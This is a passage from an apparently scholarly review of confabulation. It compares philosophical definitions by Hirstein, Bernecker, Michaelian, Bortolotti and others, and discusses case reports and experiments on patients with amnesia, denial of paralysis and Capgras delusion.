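Bernecker applies the same principle to healthy people under hypnosis. In an experiment he describes, a hypnotist suggested to volunteers that one of their arms belonged to someone else, then told them to forget the suggestion. When the volunteers had to pick up objects next to that arm, some used the other arm and said the nearer one was stuck or paralysed. When the researchers asked what they would say if a doctor examined the arm and found it normal, some answered that the doctor would be wrong. Bernecker concludes that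 they had no way of knowing that their beliefs were ill-grounded, so condition 5 wrongly excludes them.

In her post, Bortolotti is more careful on this point, distinguishing between not knowing the true explanation and not knowing that one's own explanation is false. A shopper cannot find out by introspection that an item's position influenced her, so her ignorance of the real cause is "faultless". But she could see that the two nightgowns in front of her are the same colour. Condition 5 only requires her to know that her explanation is ill-grounded. She could know that without knowing the real cause, so Bernecker's argument is weaker for shoppers than for people who have forgotten a hypnotist's instruction.

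Hirstein answers the charge that he is blaming people for what they cannot help by saying that his "should" is the one in "an optimally functioning car should move down the road" (quoted in Murray and Finocchiaro, *These Confabulations Are Guaranteed to Improve Your Marriage!*). A car with a flat battery should start, in the sense that a working car would, but we don't blame it for failing to. In the same sense, FD should know that she isn't clapping, even if her injury makes that impossible. The principle that "ought" implies "can" concerns obligations, so it does not apply to this functional "should".

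The answer works for patients but is hard to apply to healthy speakers. If "functioning properly" means working as well as healthy brains usually do, the shopper's brain was functioning properly, so she fails condition 5 and is not confabulating, although Hirstein wants his definition to cover healthy people. If it means functioning ideally, as the word "optimally" suggests, the shopper confabulates, but so does the man who blames the full moon. Bernecker makes a similar point about unconscious racial and other biases, which people often cannot detect in themselves in ordinary circumstances. He suspects that Hirstein could exclude them only by letting "normal conditions" mean "conditions in which nobody is confabulating", which would make the definition circular.

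### Definitions limited to memory

Some philosophers avoid the problem of shoppers and superstitions by defining only mnemonic confabulation, in which someone seems to remember an event but nothing in their past accounts for the apparent memory. They need to explain how this differs from genuine memory.

Bernecker thinks that poor grounds cannot be what distinguishes confabulation from memory, because a genuine memory can have poor grounds too. He imagines Jill, who learned that President Kennedy was assassinated in 1963. As a trick, her friends show her convincing evidence that it happened in 1964. Jill still believes it was 1963, and she is still remembering what she learned, but given this evidence she is no longer justified in believing it. Whether the case is a counterexample to Hirstein's definition depends on what "ill-grounded" means, because Jill's present evidence is bad but the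 process that gave her the belief was good.

Bernecker also argues that a confabulation can be justified. Some philosophers think that a belief is justified if it fits well with the person's other beliefs, and a patient's false stories can fit together very well. Hirstein instead requires the process behind a belief to be reliable, and Bernecker concedes that a confabulation is highly unlikely to meet that requirement.

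On Bernecker's own account, a confabulation lacks the right causal connection to the past. For him, remembering requires that if the past experience had been different, the present memory would have been different to match. Jane, another of his imaginary cases, is so depressed that she remembers every friendly person she meets as unfriendly. She meets Jennifer, who really is unfriendly, and later remembers her that way. The meeting caused Jane's apparent memory, and the memory is correct, but she would have had the same one if Jennifer had been charming. Some causal influence from a past event is therefore not enough for remembering.

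The philosopher Sarah Robins also has a causal account, which Michaelian sets out. Robins asks whether the person has kept information from the event and whether the memory is accurate. If both are true, the person remembers. If he has kept information but gets the event wrong, he misremembers, like people who study a list containing "hospital", "sick" and "nurse" and later recall seeing "doctor", which was not on it. If he is accurate but has kept nothing, he has relearned, as when someone forgets an accident and later hears about it from a friend. If he has kept nothing and is wrong, he confabulates.

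Michaelian rejects the causal requirement. He thinks remembering is a kind of imagining, done by the same mental system we use to picture the future or how things might have gone. On his view, imagining a past event counts as remembering if the process is reliable, meaning it tends to produce accurate results. Confabulating is imagining the past by an unreliable process.

To compare these accounts, suppose the retired office worker tells everyone who asks that he spent yesterday at the office, doing the inventory. One Monday his old firm does invite him in to help with the inventory. By Tuesday no trace of the visit remains in his memory, and when a nurse asks what he did yesterday, he gives his usual answer.

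| Account | What makes a memory a confabulation | Is Tuesday's answer one? |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | It is false | No, because it is true |
| Hirstein | It is ill-grounded, and the speaker should know this but does not | Yes |
| Robins | It is false, and the speaker has kept no information from the event | No, it comes out as relearning |
| Bernecker | It does not depend on the past experience in the right way | Yes, because he would have said the same after a day at home |
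| Michaelian | An unreliable process produced it | Yes, because this process usually gets yesterday wrong |

Robins's verdict is hard to defend. The man has not relearned anything, because nobody reminded him of the visit and he has not read about it. Bernecker and Michaelian point out that her scheme does not allow for a confabulation that happens to be true.

Bernecker and Michaelian agree about the office worker, but they would disagree about a woman who has lost every trace of her seventh birthday party. She pictures it from her other parties and from what she knows of her family, and she gets it right, as she usually does. Michaelian would have to say that she remembers it. On Bernecker's account she is confabulating, since she would picture the same party even if that year's party had been quite different. Many people would probably say that she has worked out what the party must have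 been like, a description that fits neither account.

Michaelian has a better argument, based on how healthy memory works. People who have seen a photograph often remember a little more of the scene than the picture showed, an effect called boundary extension. What they add is usually correct. Bernecker treats boundary extension as confabulation in one of his arguments. Michaelian replies that the effect is so common that the term "confabulation" would then cover a large share of ordinary memories and no longer be useful.

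They also disagree about which account a doctor could apply. Bernecker thinks neither has the advantage, because both depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. Michaelian answers that we can't change a patient's past experience to see whether his memory changes with it, but we can ask him many questions and count the errors. This is a fair point, though it helps less with single statements. Michaelian accepts that a faulty memory system may sometimes use a reliable process, and that the patient is then remembering, so a count of errors can show that a patient confabulates without showing whether a particular statement is a confabulation.

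Michaelian adds a second level to his account, in which people monitor their apparent memories and reject some of them. This monitoring resembles the check that fails in Hirstein's account. Patients whose memory and monitoring are both unreliable accept most of their confabulations. If only the memory is unreliable, the patient rejects most of what it produces. Michaelian still calls these rejected memories confabulations, although the patient neither believes nor asserts them. Hirstein's definition excludes them because it requires a claim and a belief. So philosophers disagree about whether confabulation involves belief partly because some apply the word to a faulty process and others to the statement it produces.

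### Definitions that start from healthy speakers

Bortolotti and Cox also object that definitions like Hirstein's list only the faults of confabulation. They think confabulation may also give people some control over their mental life, and so help them build or preserve a sense of who they are. In her post, Bortolotti adds that a confident answer makes a better impression than "I don't know" and lets speakers keep seeing themselves as competent and coherent.

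These are mostly practical benefits. Bortolotti has argued that confabulation can also bring epistemic benefits, meaning gains in knowledge or in the ability to acquire it. As Murray and Finocchiaro summarise her argument, people who appear competent may find it easier to exchange information with others, and people who think of themselves as acting for reasons may get better at doing so. This is plausible, but it is a conjecture about long-term effects, and a person might sometimes learn more by admitting that they don't know. Bortolotti herself says that if the resulting self-image is very far from reality, it may be better to leave some questions about oneself unanswered.

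Philosophers call an error "epistemically innocent" when it comes with an epistemic benefit that the person could not get otherwise. Recalling "doctor" from the list of hospital words is a good candidate, since Michaelian thinks the error is an unavoidable by-product of a flexible memory that also lets us imagine the future. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2018), in *The epistemic innocence of clinical memory distortions*, extend the idea to patients. But Michaelian says that when patients' memory and monitoring have both failed, their confabulations remain to some degree "culpable", even if they turn out to have benefits of this kind. By "culpable" he means that the confabulations reflect deficient abilities, not that the patients are to blame.

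None of this shows Hirstein's conditions are wrong. A definition of fever need not mention that fever can help the body fight an infection. A definition of confabulation should mention benefits only if they are part of what makes something a confabulation, and some philosophers think they are.

Coltheart, who traces healthy people's confabulations to a drive for understanding, worked with Martha Turner on a definition that also covers patients. Hirstein reports that they defined confabulation as "providing an answer to an unanswerable question". The shopper fits this definition because she has no access to the real cause of her choice but, when somebody asks her for it, gives a reason that makes sense. The man with the key in his left hand fits too.

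The definition also covers a student who guesses in an exam, so it needs something like Hirstein's conditions on belief and confidence. It leaves out the dentist who set off for his clinic without being asked anything. The greatest difficulty is that some amnesic patients do not confabulate. They face the same unanswerable questions and presumably have the same drive to explain, yet they say that they don't know. These patients and the Premola experiment both suggest that, while a drive to explain may account for the shopper, something else must go wrong in patients who confabulate.

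Murray and Finocchiaro also take healthy speakers as the standard case, and think it is a historical accident that doctors studied patients first. They call their theory teleological because it defines confabulation by its purpose. They think confabulation helps people live and work together, and they describe two situations in which it does.

The first is a choice between things that are practically identical, such as boxes of the same pasta on a shelf. Comparing them would waste time, so it is efficient to pick one at random. But people also benefit from seeming predictable, since others cooperate more easily with someone whose behaviour makes sense. When asked why they took that box, they give a reason.

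The second case is marriage. Murray and Finocchiaro put the likelihood of divorce at between 40% and 60%, depending on the group. In a study they cite, people estimated the risk for their own relationship at 22.6% on average, and the most common answer was zero. Murray and Finocchiaro argue that such optimism helps couples get through bad periods. It may, although some of those who answered zero may have had good reason, for instance after thirty happy years. Couples who idealise each other also report being more in love, but this could be because people in love idealise their partners.

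Murray and Finocchiaro's theory depends on what these speakers know. In another study, people overrated their partner's looks but could report accurately how attractive other people found the partner. Murray and Finocchiaro infer that these people had the information and were ignoring it. They call this wilful ignorance. What people care about keeps certain thoughts from occurring to them, so they ignore the information without deciding to. Murray and Finocchiaro keep Hirstein's conditions on claim, belief, poor grounds and confidence, but replace conditions 4 and 5 with the single condition that the speaker wilfully ignores the fact that the thought is ill-grounded.

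They also argue separately against condition 5. If "should" means what would be best all things considered, they say, the condition is false, because it may be better for a speaker to confabulate. If it means what a perfect reasoner would do, they say, the condition is trivial, because nobody reasons perfectly. But Hirstein uses "should" in a third, functional sense, which this argument doesn't address. To reject the condition in that sense, they need their larger claim that a mind that confabulates about pasta and marriage is working as it should.

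Wilful ignorance describes the marriage case better than the shopping case. Murray and Finocchiaro say that the random choice of a box is largely invisible to the shopper, but people cannot ignore what they have no access to. They would do better to say that the shopper ignores the visible fact that the boxes are alike.

Patients are the hardest cases for Murray and Finocchiaro. They place speakers on a continuum by how easily each can drop the claim when circumstances change. Someone with an idealised view of a spouse can be more realistic in an anonymous questionnaire, whereas a patient with Capgras delusion can hardly shift at all. But wilful ignorance requires that the speaker has the relevant information or could easily infer it, and fails to use it because it would get in the way of something he cares about. The office worker has lost all trace of yesterday, so he may have nothing to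 ignore. The man with the key lacks the information because of his operation, not because of anything he cares about. Murray and Finocchiaro describe such patients as people in whom a normal ability has gone wrong, but their definition seems to exclude many of them.

The theory makes a testable prediction. Murray and Finocchiaro suggest asking people who have just signed up for a marathon how likely they are to stick to their training. They expect people to be less inclined to confabulate when they answer anonymously, and anonymity to make the most difference to those who care most about the race. Hirstein's conditions lead to no such prediction.

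### Whether there is one thing to define

Each of these definitions works well for some cases and badly for others. Pluralists, as Murray and Finocchiaro describe their view, conclude that "confabulation" names several different psychological phenomena that resemble each other only superficially.

Bortolotti and Cox do not argue for pluralism, but they provide some of the best support for it. They point out that confabulation occurs in many conditions and in healthy people, that the impairments behind it probably involve different parts of the brain, and that no single theory explains how it arises. They therefore define it by the surface features that the cases share, such as poor grounds and confidence. In her post *Epistemic definitions of delusion and confabulation*, Bortolotti says that this seems to be the only type of definition that captures the whole phenomenon, though it cannot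 draw a sharp line between illness and ordinary error.

Murray and Finocchiaro reply that pluralists risk confusing confabulation with delusions and other irrational beliefs, which would make it harder to diagnose and treat. But pluralism seems at least as likely to help, because a doctor who thinks that amnesia and denial of paralysis involve different faults has good reason to look for separate tests and treatments. They also reply that their own theory is a unified one, and that "the proof will be in the pudding". So far, the theory fits cases involving married couples much better than cases of amnesia.

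Hirstein's two-stage theory challenges pluralism more directly, because it proposes a common cause. If every confabulating patient turned out to have a damaged source of knowledge and a failed check on it, their resemblance would be more than superficial. The theory would still not cover the shopper, since nobody supposes that her brain is damaged. If the cases share only surface features, evidence about one group does not automatically apply to another. The dentist's actions are good evidence about his own beliefs, but very little evidence about whether the shopper believes what she says about the colour of the nightgown.

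## What single patients say and do: case reports and bedside tests

Moscovitch (1995), in the chapter *Confabulation*, uses a 1987 interview to show what he means by "honest lying". It is one of the fullest published conversations with a confabulating patient. The patient, HW, was a 61-year-old man who had bled into the space around his brain. Surgeons had put a clip near the anterior communicating artery, and he was left with widespread damage to both frontal lobes. His temporal lobes were intact.

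### A marriage of four months

HW gave his age as 40, then 42, then corrected himself to 62. He said he had been married to Martha for about four months and that they had four children, then laughed and said, "Not bad for 4 months!" So he had noticed that something was wrong with his story before the interviewer challenged it. He said the eldest child was 32 and the youngest 22, which was close to the truth.

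When the interviewer asked HW how he had got these children in four months, he answered, "They're adopted," though nobody had mentioned adoption. The interviewer then asked whether he had wanted to adopt such old children immediately after the wedding. HW changed his story, saying that he and Martha had adopted two of them before they married and two since.

When the interviewer asked whether all this sounded a little strange, HW laughed again and agreed that it was "a little strange". But when the interviewer told him his record showed a marriage of over thirty years, he said this did not sound more reasonable. Asked whether he really believed he had been married for four months, he said yes. A thirty-year marriage to the same woman struck him as "very strange", a stronger description than any he gave of his own version.

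HW also said that his parents had been at the wedding, and that his father was 95 or 96 and his mother ten years younger. Both had died years before, in their seventies. When the interviewer asked whether he had really married for the first time at 61, HW said he had been married before. He said this earlier marriage took place two years ago, but also that it took place when he was 50. He agreed that the couple had divorced, and when the interviewer pointed out that this would be difficult for a Catholic, he replied that the first marriage was invalid.

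Moscovitch divides these answers into primary and secondary confabulations. HW's answer of four months is primary, because he was only trying to report what seemed true. The adoptions are secondary, because he invented them to reconcile the four months with his grown-up children, whom he remembered correctly. The old theory that patients fill gaps to save embarrassment may explain the adoptions, but it does not explain why he said four months. Moscovitch thinks the same need to reconcile probably accounts for all the other false statements in the interview. That fits the invalid marriage well, but the parents' presence at the wedding resolves no contradiction, so it looks more like a second primary confabulation.

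Some of the story came from the interviewer. HW mentioned a first wife only after the interviewer made a first marriage at 61 sound unlikely, and the interviewer proposed the divorce after HW said that "not a thing" had happened to her. HW also picked up material from ordinary conversation, and once took Moscovitch for an insurance salesman because they had been talking about a friend who was one. But he didn't just agree with what he heard. He rejected the thirty-year marriage even though accepting it would have ended the awkward questions, and he came up with the adoptions himself.

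Moscovitch writes that HW volunteers false information "with little prodding". The printed interview can't confirm this, because everything HW says in it is an answer to a question. It is also only one sample of what he says. In it he said that he did not remember his wedding particularly well, but in other interviews he described it in some detail.

Patients' actions are less open to this worry. One of Moscovitch's patients treated the nurses as office staff, and another kept trying to leave the hospital for home in the evening, as if at the end of a working day. In Moscovitch's experience, patients are mostly indifferent to correction and become stubborn only when they are carrying out a plan. HW's adoption story required no action from him, so his laughter is hard to interpret. He may have only half believed the story, or he may have been as unconcerned about it as about everything else.

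Secondary confabulation also occurs in dementia. *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* (Belli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2020) describes AR, a 77-year-old woman with early Alzheimer's disease who saw pictures of foreign cities and described trips to them that she had never taken. When doctors asked why she had no photographs of these trips, she gave plausible reasons.

Moscovitch lists unawareness of the whole condition among the typical features of confabulation. AR fits this description, since she did not think her memory was failing, but Belli and colleagues' other patient, AG, does not. AG, an office worker in his late fifties, complained of his bad memory, and his rating of his difficulties nearly matched his carer's. He also said that his wife gave him sleeping pills every night so that she could see a lover, and that his sister was stealing from his house. He made no false statements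 on the 165 questions of the Confabulation Battery, which is surprising because he could recall nothing after a delay on three other tests.

If AG's stories are confabulations, his case shows that someone can confabulate while knowing that his memory is poor. Belli and colleagues considered calling the stories delusions but decided against it, partly because he seemed worried rather than jealous or angry. That is a weak reason for the distinction. His wife also filed for divorce soon after his symptoms began, so his suspicions may have had some basis.

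### Denied paralysis

FD, the woman who said she was clapping, was a patient of the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran. He asked whether she could point to his nose with her paralysed left hand, and she said she could. He asked her to do it, then asked whether she was pointing, and she said she was. Asked whether she could clearly see the hand pointing, she replied, "Yes I can, it is about 2 inches from your nose." When he asked her to clap, she made the movements with only her right hand.

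FD gave no reason for her failure to move, because in her view she had not failed. Ramachandran (1996), in *The evolutionary biology of self-deception, laughter, dreaming and depression*, quotes reasons that other patients gave, such as "I have arthritis" and "I don't feel like moving it right now". One of his patients complained that medical students had been probing all day. The course notes *Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* add "I've never been very ambidextrous" and mention a patient who later remembered moving the arm.

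In giving an excuse of this kind, the patient with arthritis admits that the arm did not move and disputes only the cause, whereas FD denies that the arm stayed still. Writers call both responses "confabulation". Hirstein uses the word for patients' claims that they moved and for their reasons for not moving, and Moscovitch applies it to claims that the patient can still do things that need the paralysed limb. If the word covered only the added reasons, FD, one of the most striking patients in this literature, would not count as confabulating.

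According to Scientific American's *Mind Over Body*, Ramachandran and Diane Rogers-Ramachandran studied three women in their late seventies who were using wheelchairs after strokes. They asked the women whether they could walk, whether they could use both hands, the right hand and the left hand, and whether both hands were equally strong. All three answered yes to every question, even in front of a mirror. But for each question that concerned the paralysis, "yes" was the answer that denied it, so a confused or merely agreeable patient would have given the same replies.

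Standard interviews guard against this to some extent. Beccherle and colleagues describe one that begins with open questions, such as "How is your left arm?" The examiner then asks the patient to touch the examiner's hand and say whether she has done so. In another, the examiner tells the patient that her doctors think the arm is partly paralysed, and asks whether she agrees. A patient who was merely being agreeable would say yes and so admit the paralysis. Patients who still deny it after all these forms of question are doing more than agreeing with the examiner. FD's answer of two inches also went well beyond a yes, although Ramachandran had invited her to say what she saw.

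Many of these patients also have neglect, a tendency to ignore everything on one side, but ignoring the paralysed arm probably doesn't explain what they say about it. Discover's *The Brain That Misplaced Its Body* reports Ramachandran's argument that patients with neglect will readily acknowledge an object on that side once somebody draws their attention to it. FD's attention was on her left hand throughout, and she still said it was pointing.

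### Denied blindness

When Ferreira and colleagues showed scissors to a man with Anton's syndrome, he reported a white coat and added no explanation. He had good reason to expect white coats in a hospital, so his answer may have been an inference about his surroundings that he presented as something he saw.

Patients who deny their blindness say they can see, and Hirstein uses "confabulation" mainly for the false descriptions they give when asked what they see. Moscovitch mentions patients with damage to the visual cortex who describe in detail a person who is not there. Holding up an object and asking what it is implies that the patient can see something, which encourages him to name something. A better test is to ask what he sees when nothing is there. Hirstein quotes Norman Geschwind on a patient who gave "confabulatory responses" when there was nothing in front of him to report.

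Some blind patients admit that they can't see but blame something other than their blindness. Seneca wrote of a woman in his household who did not know that she had gone blind and kept asking her attendant to move her because the house was dark. She blamed the room, much as the patient with arthritis admits that the arm is still and blames the joint. Seneca was not a doctor and did not examine her, but his story illustrates that "denies blindness" covers at least two different claims. A patient may report seeing a white coat that isn't there, or may accept that she sees nothing and be wrong only about why.

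### The impostor father

*Capgras syndrome* (Hirstein and Ramachandran, 1997) describes DS, a 30-year-old Brazilian who had spent three weeks in a coma after a traffic accident. He recovered his speech and seemed alert and intelligent, but for two years he had regarded his father, and less firmly his mother, as an impostor. When asked why, he said, "He looks exactly like my father but he really isn't," and added that the man was a nice guy.

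The interviewer then asked DS why this man was pretending to be his father. DS replied that this was what was so surprising, and wondered why anyone would want to do that. "Maybe my father employed him to take care of me", he said, adding that his father might have paid the man some money.

Hirstein's later introduction to the subject quotes what must be the same answer as "Perhaps my father paid him to take care of me". This shorter version leaves out the surprise and makes a puzzled guess look like a ready explanation. Hirstein's definition of confabulation requires confidence. DS was confident that the man was not his father, but not that anyone had hired him, so the impostor claim fits the definition and the remark about payment probably doesn't. Yet Hirstein gives the remark about payment as his example of what people have called confabulation in these patients. Elsewhere he applies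 the word to the impostor story itself, as he and Ramachandran did when they wrote of a "confabulatory delusion".

The interviewer's question also presupposed that somebody was pretending, when DS had so far said only that the man was not his father. Still, questions did not create the delusion, because DS made similar claims unprompted. He once said of a cheque that "they sent it to the other DS". During a test in which he only had to judge where a woman in a series of photographs was looking, he said at the eighth picture that this was a different, older woman, although all the pictures showed the same model.

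DS's parents reported that he never took them for impostors when they spoke by telephone. Hirstein and Ramachandran infer that the damage had cut the link between recognising a face and the feeling that normally comes with it. To test this, they measured skin conductance, which rises with the slight sweating that accompanies emotion, while DS looked at familiar and unfamiliar faces. Five of six healthy students responded significantly more strongly to familiar faces. DS showed no significant difference in three sessions.

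His results varied more than that suggests. In the first session his average response was 0.12 units to familiar faces and 0.03 to strangers, but this fourfold difference could easily have been chance, because the two sets had only seven and eight photographs. In the third session his response to strangers was larger, 0.72 against 0.46. With so few photographs, the test could also have missed a real difference, so the results are fair support for the explanation but not proof. The delusion's absence on the telephone is at least as strong evidence, though it is known only from his parents' report.

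### Whether patients who deny paralysis act as if they could move

If FD thought she could use her left hand, she should have been willing to try a task that needed it. In *Anosognosia in parietal lobe syndrome* (1995), Ramachandran gave patients who denied their paralysis a choice between a one-handed task and a two-handed one. They chose the two-handed task on 17 of 18 trials. Although they failed at it repeatedly, they showed no frustration and did not learn to choose the other task. He concluded that they had no "tacit knowledge" of the paralysis, meaning knowledge they did not put into words.

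Another of his experiments is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. He ran cold water, which stimulates the organ of balance, into the left ear of a patient called BM. She then said that she had been paralysed continuously for several days. Ramachandran describes this as a repressed memory surfacing. If he is right, her brain had been recording the paralysis while she was denying it, which is surely a kind of tacit knowledge. His conclusion could mean only that patients have no knowledge that guides their choices, which would be consistent with both results. Or BM may have first noticed the paralysis after the water and inferred from being in hospital that it had lasted for days.

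Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012), in *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, devised a test of this that does not depend on what patients say or choose. When healthy people draw straight lines with one hand and circles with the other, the movements interfere and the lines bulge into ovals. Garbarini and colleagues reasoned that if a patient's brain plans a circle for the paralysed left hand, the plan should distort the lines the healthy right hand draws.

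The study included three patients who denied their paralysis, five paralysed patients who were aware of it, ten healthy people aged 60 to 80, and two patients with motor neglect, who can move the left hand but tend not to use it. Everyone wore a blindfold. In separate twelve-second trials, they drew lines with the right hand alone, drew lines while trying to draw circles with the left, or drew lines while only imagining the circles. A tablet recorded how far the right hand strayed from the vertical.

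The three patients who denied their paralysis drew ovals. The effect was significant in each patient individually, and as a group they did not differ from the healthy people. None of the five patients who were aware of their paralysis showed the effect, nor did the two with motor neglect. The three who denied their paralysis rated the performance of their motionless left hand at 3, 4 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 4.

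This suggests that the claim to have moved is not a story made up for the examiner. These patients were apparently planning the movement, and in a healthy person such a plan reliably predicts what the hand is about to do. Garbarini and colleagues suggest that aware patients no longer try to move the hand, perhaps because their brains have learned that it is paralysed. The unaware patients' failure to learn this can't easily be explained by a lack of time, since they were tested 28 to 62 days after their strokes and the aware patients 25 to 60 days after theirs. None of this explains why FD reported a distance of two inches, because planning to point doesn't involve seeing the finger.

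In the experiment, ovals appeared only when the patients tried to move the left hand. Imagining the circles was a separate condition, and it produced no ovals in any group. Beccherle and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they describe the patients as merely imagining the left hand's movement and take the experiment to show that the patients' imagination is intact.

Three patients is a very small sample, but the task also has a timing version. Healthy people reaching for an easy target with one hand slow down if the other hand is reaching for a difficult one. The timing study compared only one patient who denied paralysis with six patients who were aware of their paralysis and twenty healthy people. The healthy hand of the patient who denied paralysis slowed in the same way. *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors* (Garbarini and Pia, 2013)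 reviews both kinds of experiment.

Other evidence suggests that some patients who deny their paralysis do know about it. Garbarini and colleagues report a 2010 study by Cocchini and others, who gave patients tasks that people usually do with two hands but can manage with one. Most of those who denied their paralysis set about the tasks as if both hands worked, but some used a one-handed method from the start, as someone who knew about the paralysis would. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, a review, also mentions patients who deny that they are paralysed but avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb.

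*Implicit Selective Attention* describes a 2007 experiment in which Nardone and colleagues used reaction times to look for signs that patients who denied their paralysis knew about it. The patients had to respond to a target while distracting words appeared. They were slower than healthy people when the words related to paralysis, but not when the words were neutral. Nardone and colleagues saw this as hidden knowledge that the patients were repressing. The slowing might equally show that the words had become familiar and unpleasant to people who had spent weeks in hospital answering questions about their arms. Healthy people have not had that experience, so comparing patients with them is a poor way to decide between the two explanations.

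The results would conflict if all patients who deny paralysis had the same condition, but these patients probably do not. Garbarini and colleagues checked how their three patients approached everyday two-handed actions, and all three behaved as if they could use both hands. Their finding therefore applies to patients who act in line with what they say, and it may not hold for those who deny the paralysis but use only one hand.

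The tests also measure different things. Beccherle and colleagues describe one in which 73 brain-damaged patients compared everyday tasks, such as combing their hair and folding a sheet of paper. The patients judged how hard the tasks are in general as accurately as healthy people did, but 31% misjudged how hard the tasks would be for themselves. Some patients did well on this test but badly on another that also used drawings of everyday actions, and others did the reverse. The symptom also fluctuates. A patient can give a sensible answer one moment and deny the paralysis the next, so two tests on the same afternoon may give different results even if neither is wrong. What patients believe when their words and actions conflict is a philosophical question.

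### Suggestion, and how far one patient's case goes

Anna Berti, who worked on the line-drawing experiment, says in *Discovering That Denial of Paralysis Is Not Just a Problem* that patients will make up stories to explain why they have not moved "if prodded for hours". If that is typical, the excuses result partly from the interview, and a patient whom nobody pressed might deny the paralysis without offering an explanation.

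A patient can readily adopt someone else's story, as DS did with his father's. The father walked into DS's room and told him that he was the real father, that the man DS had been living with was an impostor, and that he had sent the impostor away to China. DS then told the doctors that his father had brought him in and that the other man had "gone back to China". Within a week DS was saying that the impostor had returned, so his father had changed the details of the delusion for a few days without removing it.

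Suggestion can also make a patient admit the truth. Scientific American reports a preliminary finding by Ramachandran, who injected salt water into the arm of a woman who denied her paralysis and told her it was a paralysing anaesthetic. She then acknowledged that the arm was paralysed. She may have needed an acceptable reason for the paralysis before she could notice it, or she may just have believed her doctor. Beccherle and colleagues warn that patients who repeat the same interview several times learn the expected replies, and so appear to have recovered when they have not.

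A single patient can settle some questions. HW's case proves that a person can call his own story strange and, moments later, say he believes it. *Illusory hand movements in the absence of asomatognosia* describes BG, who felt his hand moving when it was still but had no relevant sign of the disorders of body awareness that usually accompany this feeling. So a false sense of movement does not by itself make someone deny a paralysis, however often the two occur together.

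Single cases cannot show how common such behaviour is, because doctors publish the patients who surprise them. In one group study cited in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, 12 of 42 patients with damage to the right side of the brain (29%) were unaware of their weakness. According to *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, about a third of patients claimed to have moved when asked to use one limb, and about half when asked to use both. Some of these patients had not explicitly denied being paralysed.

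Single cases also cannot show that confabulating patients share a cause. HW and DS both had frontal damage, as one would expect from Hirstein's two-stage theory. But in Garbarini and colleagues' study, damage clearly reached the frontal lobe in only one of the three patients who denied their paralysis, compared with four of the five who knew they were paralysed. Garbarini and colleagues caution that their groups are too small for conclusions about anatomy, and Hirstein acknowledges that damage further back may temporarily disturb the frontal lobes. Testing for a shared cause would take many more patients, including people with frontal damage who do not confabulate.

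## What tests of patient groups show about memory loss and schizophrenia

Armin Schnider's research group in Geneva compares amnesic patients who confabulate with those who do not, mainly using a picture test. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes the test as a way to check whether people can sense that a memory concerns the present.

### The picture task

A patient looks at a long series of line drawings, one at a time. Some appear twice, and for each drawing he has to say whether he has already seen it. In this first run he can rely on familiarity, because if the drawing of a kettle looks familiar, he must have seen it a few minutes ago.

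After a break of up to an hour, he sees the same drawings in a different order. He has to ignore the first run and say yes only when a drawing comes up for the second time in the new run. Familiarity no longer helps, because he has seen all the drawings before. The kettle may well look familiar the first time it comes up in this run, but the right answer is no.

Healthy people rarely get this wrong. Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, gave 19 healthy adults a version with photographs and no break between the runs. They correctly said no to about 96% of photographs on their first appearance in the second run. Amnesic patients who do not confabulate find the task harder, but do about equally badly in both runs. Patients with behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, in which they act on their confabulations, get much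 worse in the second run, saying yes to many drawings that have not yet appeared in it.

Schnider's group turns this into a score by dividing the wrong yeses by the correct ones in each run, then subtracting the first run's result from the second's. A patient who spots 30 repeats in each run, but wrongly says yes to 3 new drawings in the first run and 18 in the second, scores 18/30 minus 3/30, or 0.5. A patient who said yes to everything would score zero, so the score does not just measure a habit of agreeing. In the group's early studies, healthy people and non-confabulating patients scored below 0.3, and patients who acted on their confabulations scored 0.3 or more.

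Schnider thinks these patients make the same mistake with the drawings as in daily life. One of them, a retired psychiatrist, kept leaving her therapy sessions because she thought she had patients to see. On his theory, a memory of her working life came to mind and her brain failed to mark it as out of date. He cites as support that patients who make more of these errors are also more disoriented, and that their scores improve as they recover their sense of reality. In 14 patients who confused reality in this way, the damage overlapped most at the back of the orbitofrontal cortex, near the midline. The same area was active when healthy people did repeated runs of the task.

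Recordings of healthy people's brain waves suggest that the filter works early. In the second run, the response to pictures not yet shown in that run differed from the response to all other pictures after 200 to 300 milliseconds. In the first run, the responses to new and repeated pictures differed later, at 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider concludes that the brain determines whether a memory concerns the present before the person recognises what the memory is. If so, we should not expect patients to notice when the filter fails, which would help explain why they are so sure of themselves.

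Responding to a drawing of a kettle is still very different from expecting an imaginary appointment. Schnider's group has a second task that more closely resembles the problem on the ward, where patients keep expecting things that never happen. The psychiatrist, for example, kept going to look for her patients although she never found them. Animals normally stop choosing something once it no longer brings a reward, which psychologists call extinction. Monkeys with damage to this part of the orbitofrontal cortex have trouble stopping. Schnider hypothesizes that the human brain uses the same signal that produces extinction to mark a memory as irrelevant to the present.

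In this task the patient sees two faces and has to predict which one will have a black disk on its nose. The disk stays with the same face for several trials. Then it fails to appear, which means it has switched to the other face, so the patient should now choose that face.

### Which forms go together

In *Forms of confabulation* (2012), Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen, Schnider and colleagues gave both tasks to 29 patients with severe amnesia and looked for all four of Schnider's forms of confabulation. Each patient had suffered a first brain injury, such as a burst aneurysm, a stroke or a lack of oxygen.

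The researchers measured intrusions by counting the false words a patient added when recalling a list. They measured momentary confabulations with Dalla Barba's questionnaire, which only 19 patients took. Ten patients met the criteria for behaviourally spontaneous confabulation because they acted on their stories and were disoriented. Five of them kept trying to leave for work. One woman prepared for dinner guests, and one man believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, even though they visited him regularly.

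Only one patient had fantastic confabulations. He was a 34-year-old man whose heart had stopped, probably after he took heroin. He claimed to be a spy who was in hospital on an important mission. He said armed soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter the day before and tried to kill him because of it. He spent most of his time in his room, often in bed.

| Measure | Ten patients who acted on their stories | Other patients | Statistically significant? |
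|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation, out of 20 | 9.3 | 16.6 | Yes |
| Picture-task score | 0.52 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Staying with the wrong face after the disk had moved | 74% | 24% | Yes |
| False answers about their own life and situation | 8.7 | 4.5 | Only just |
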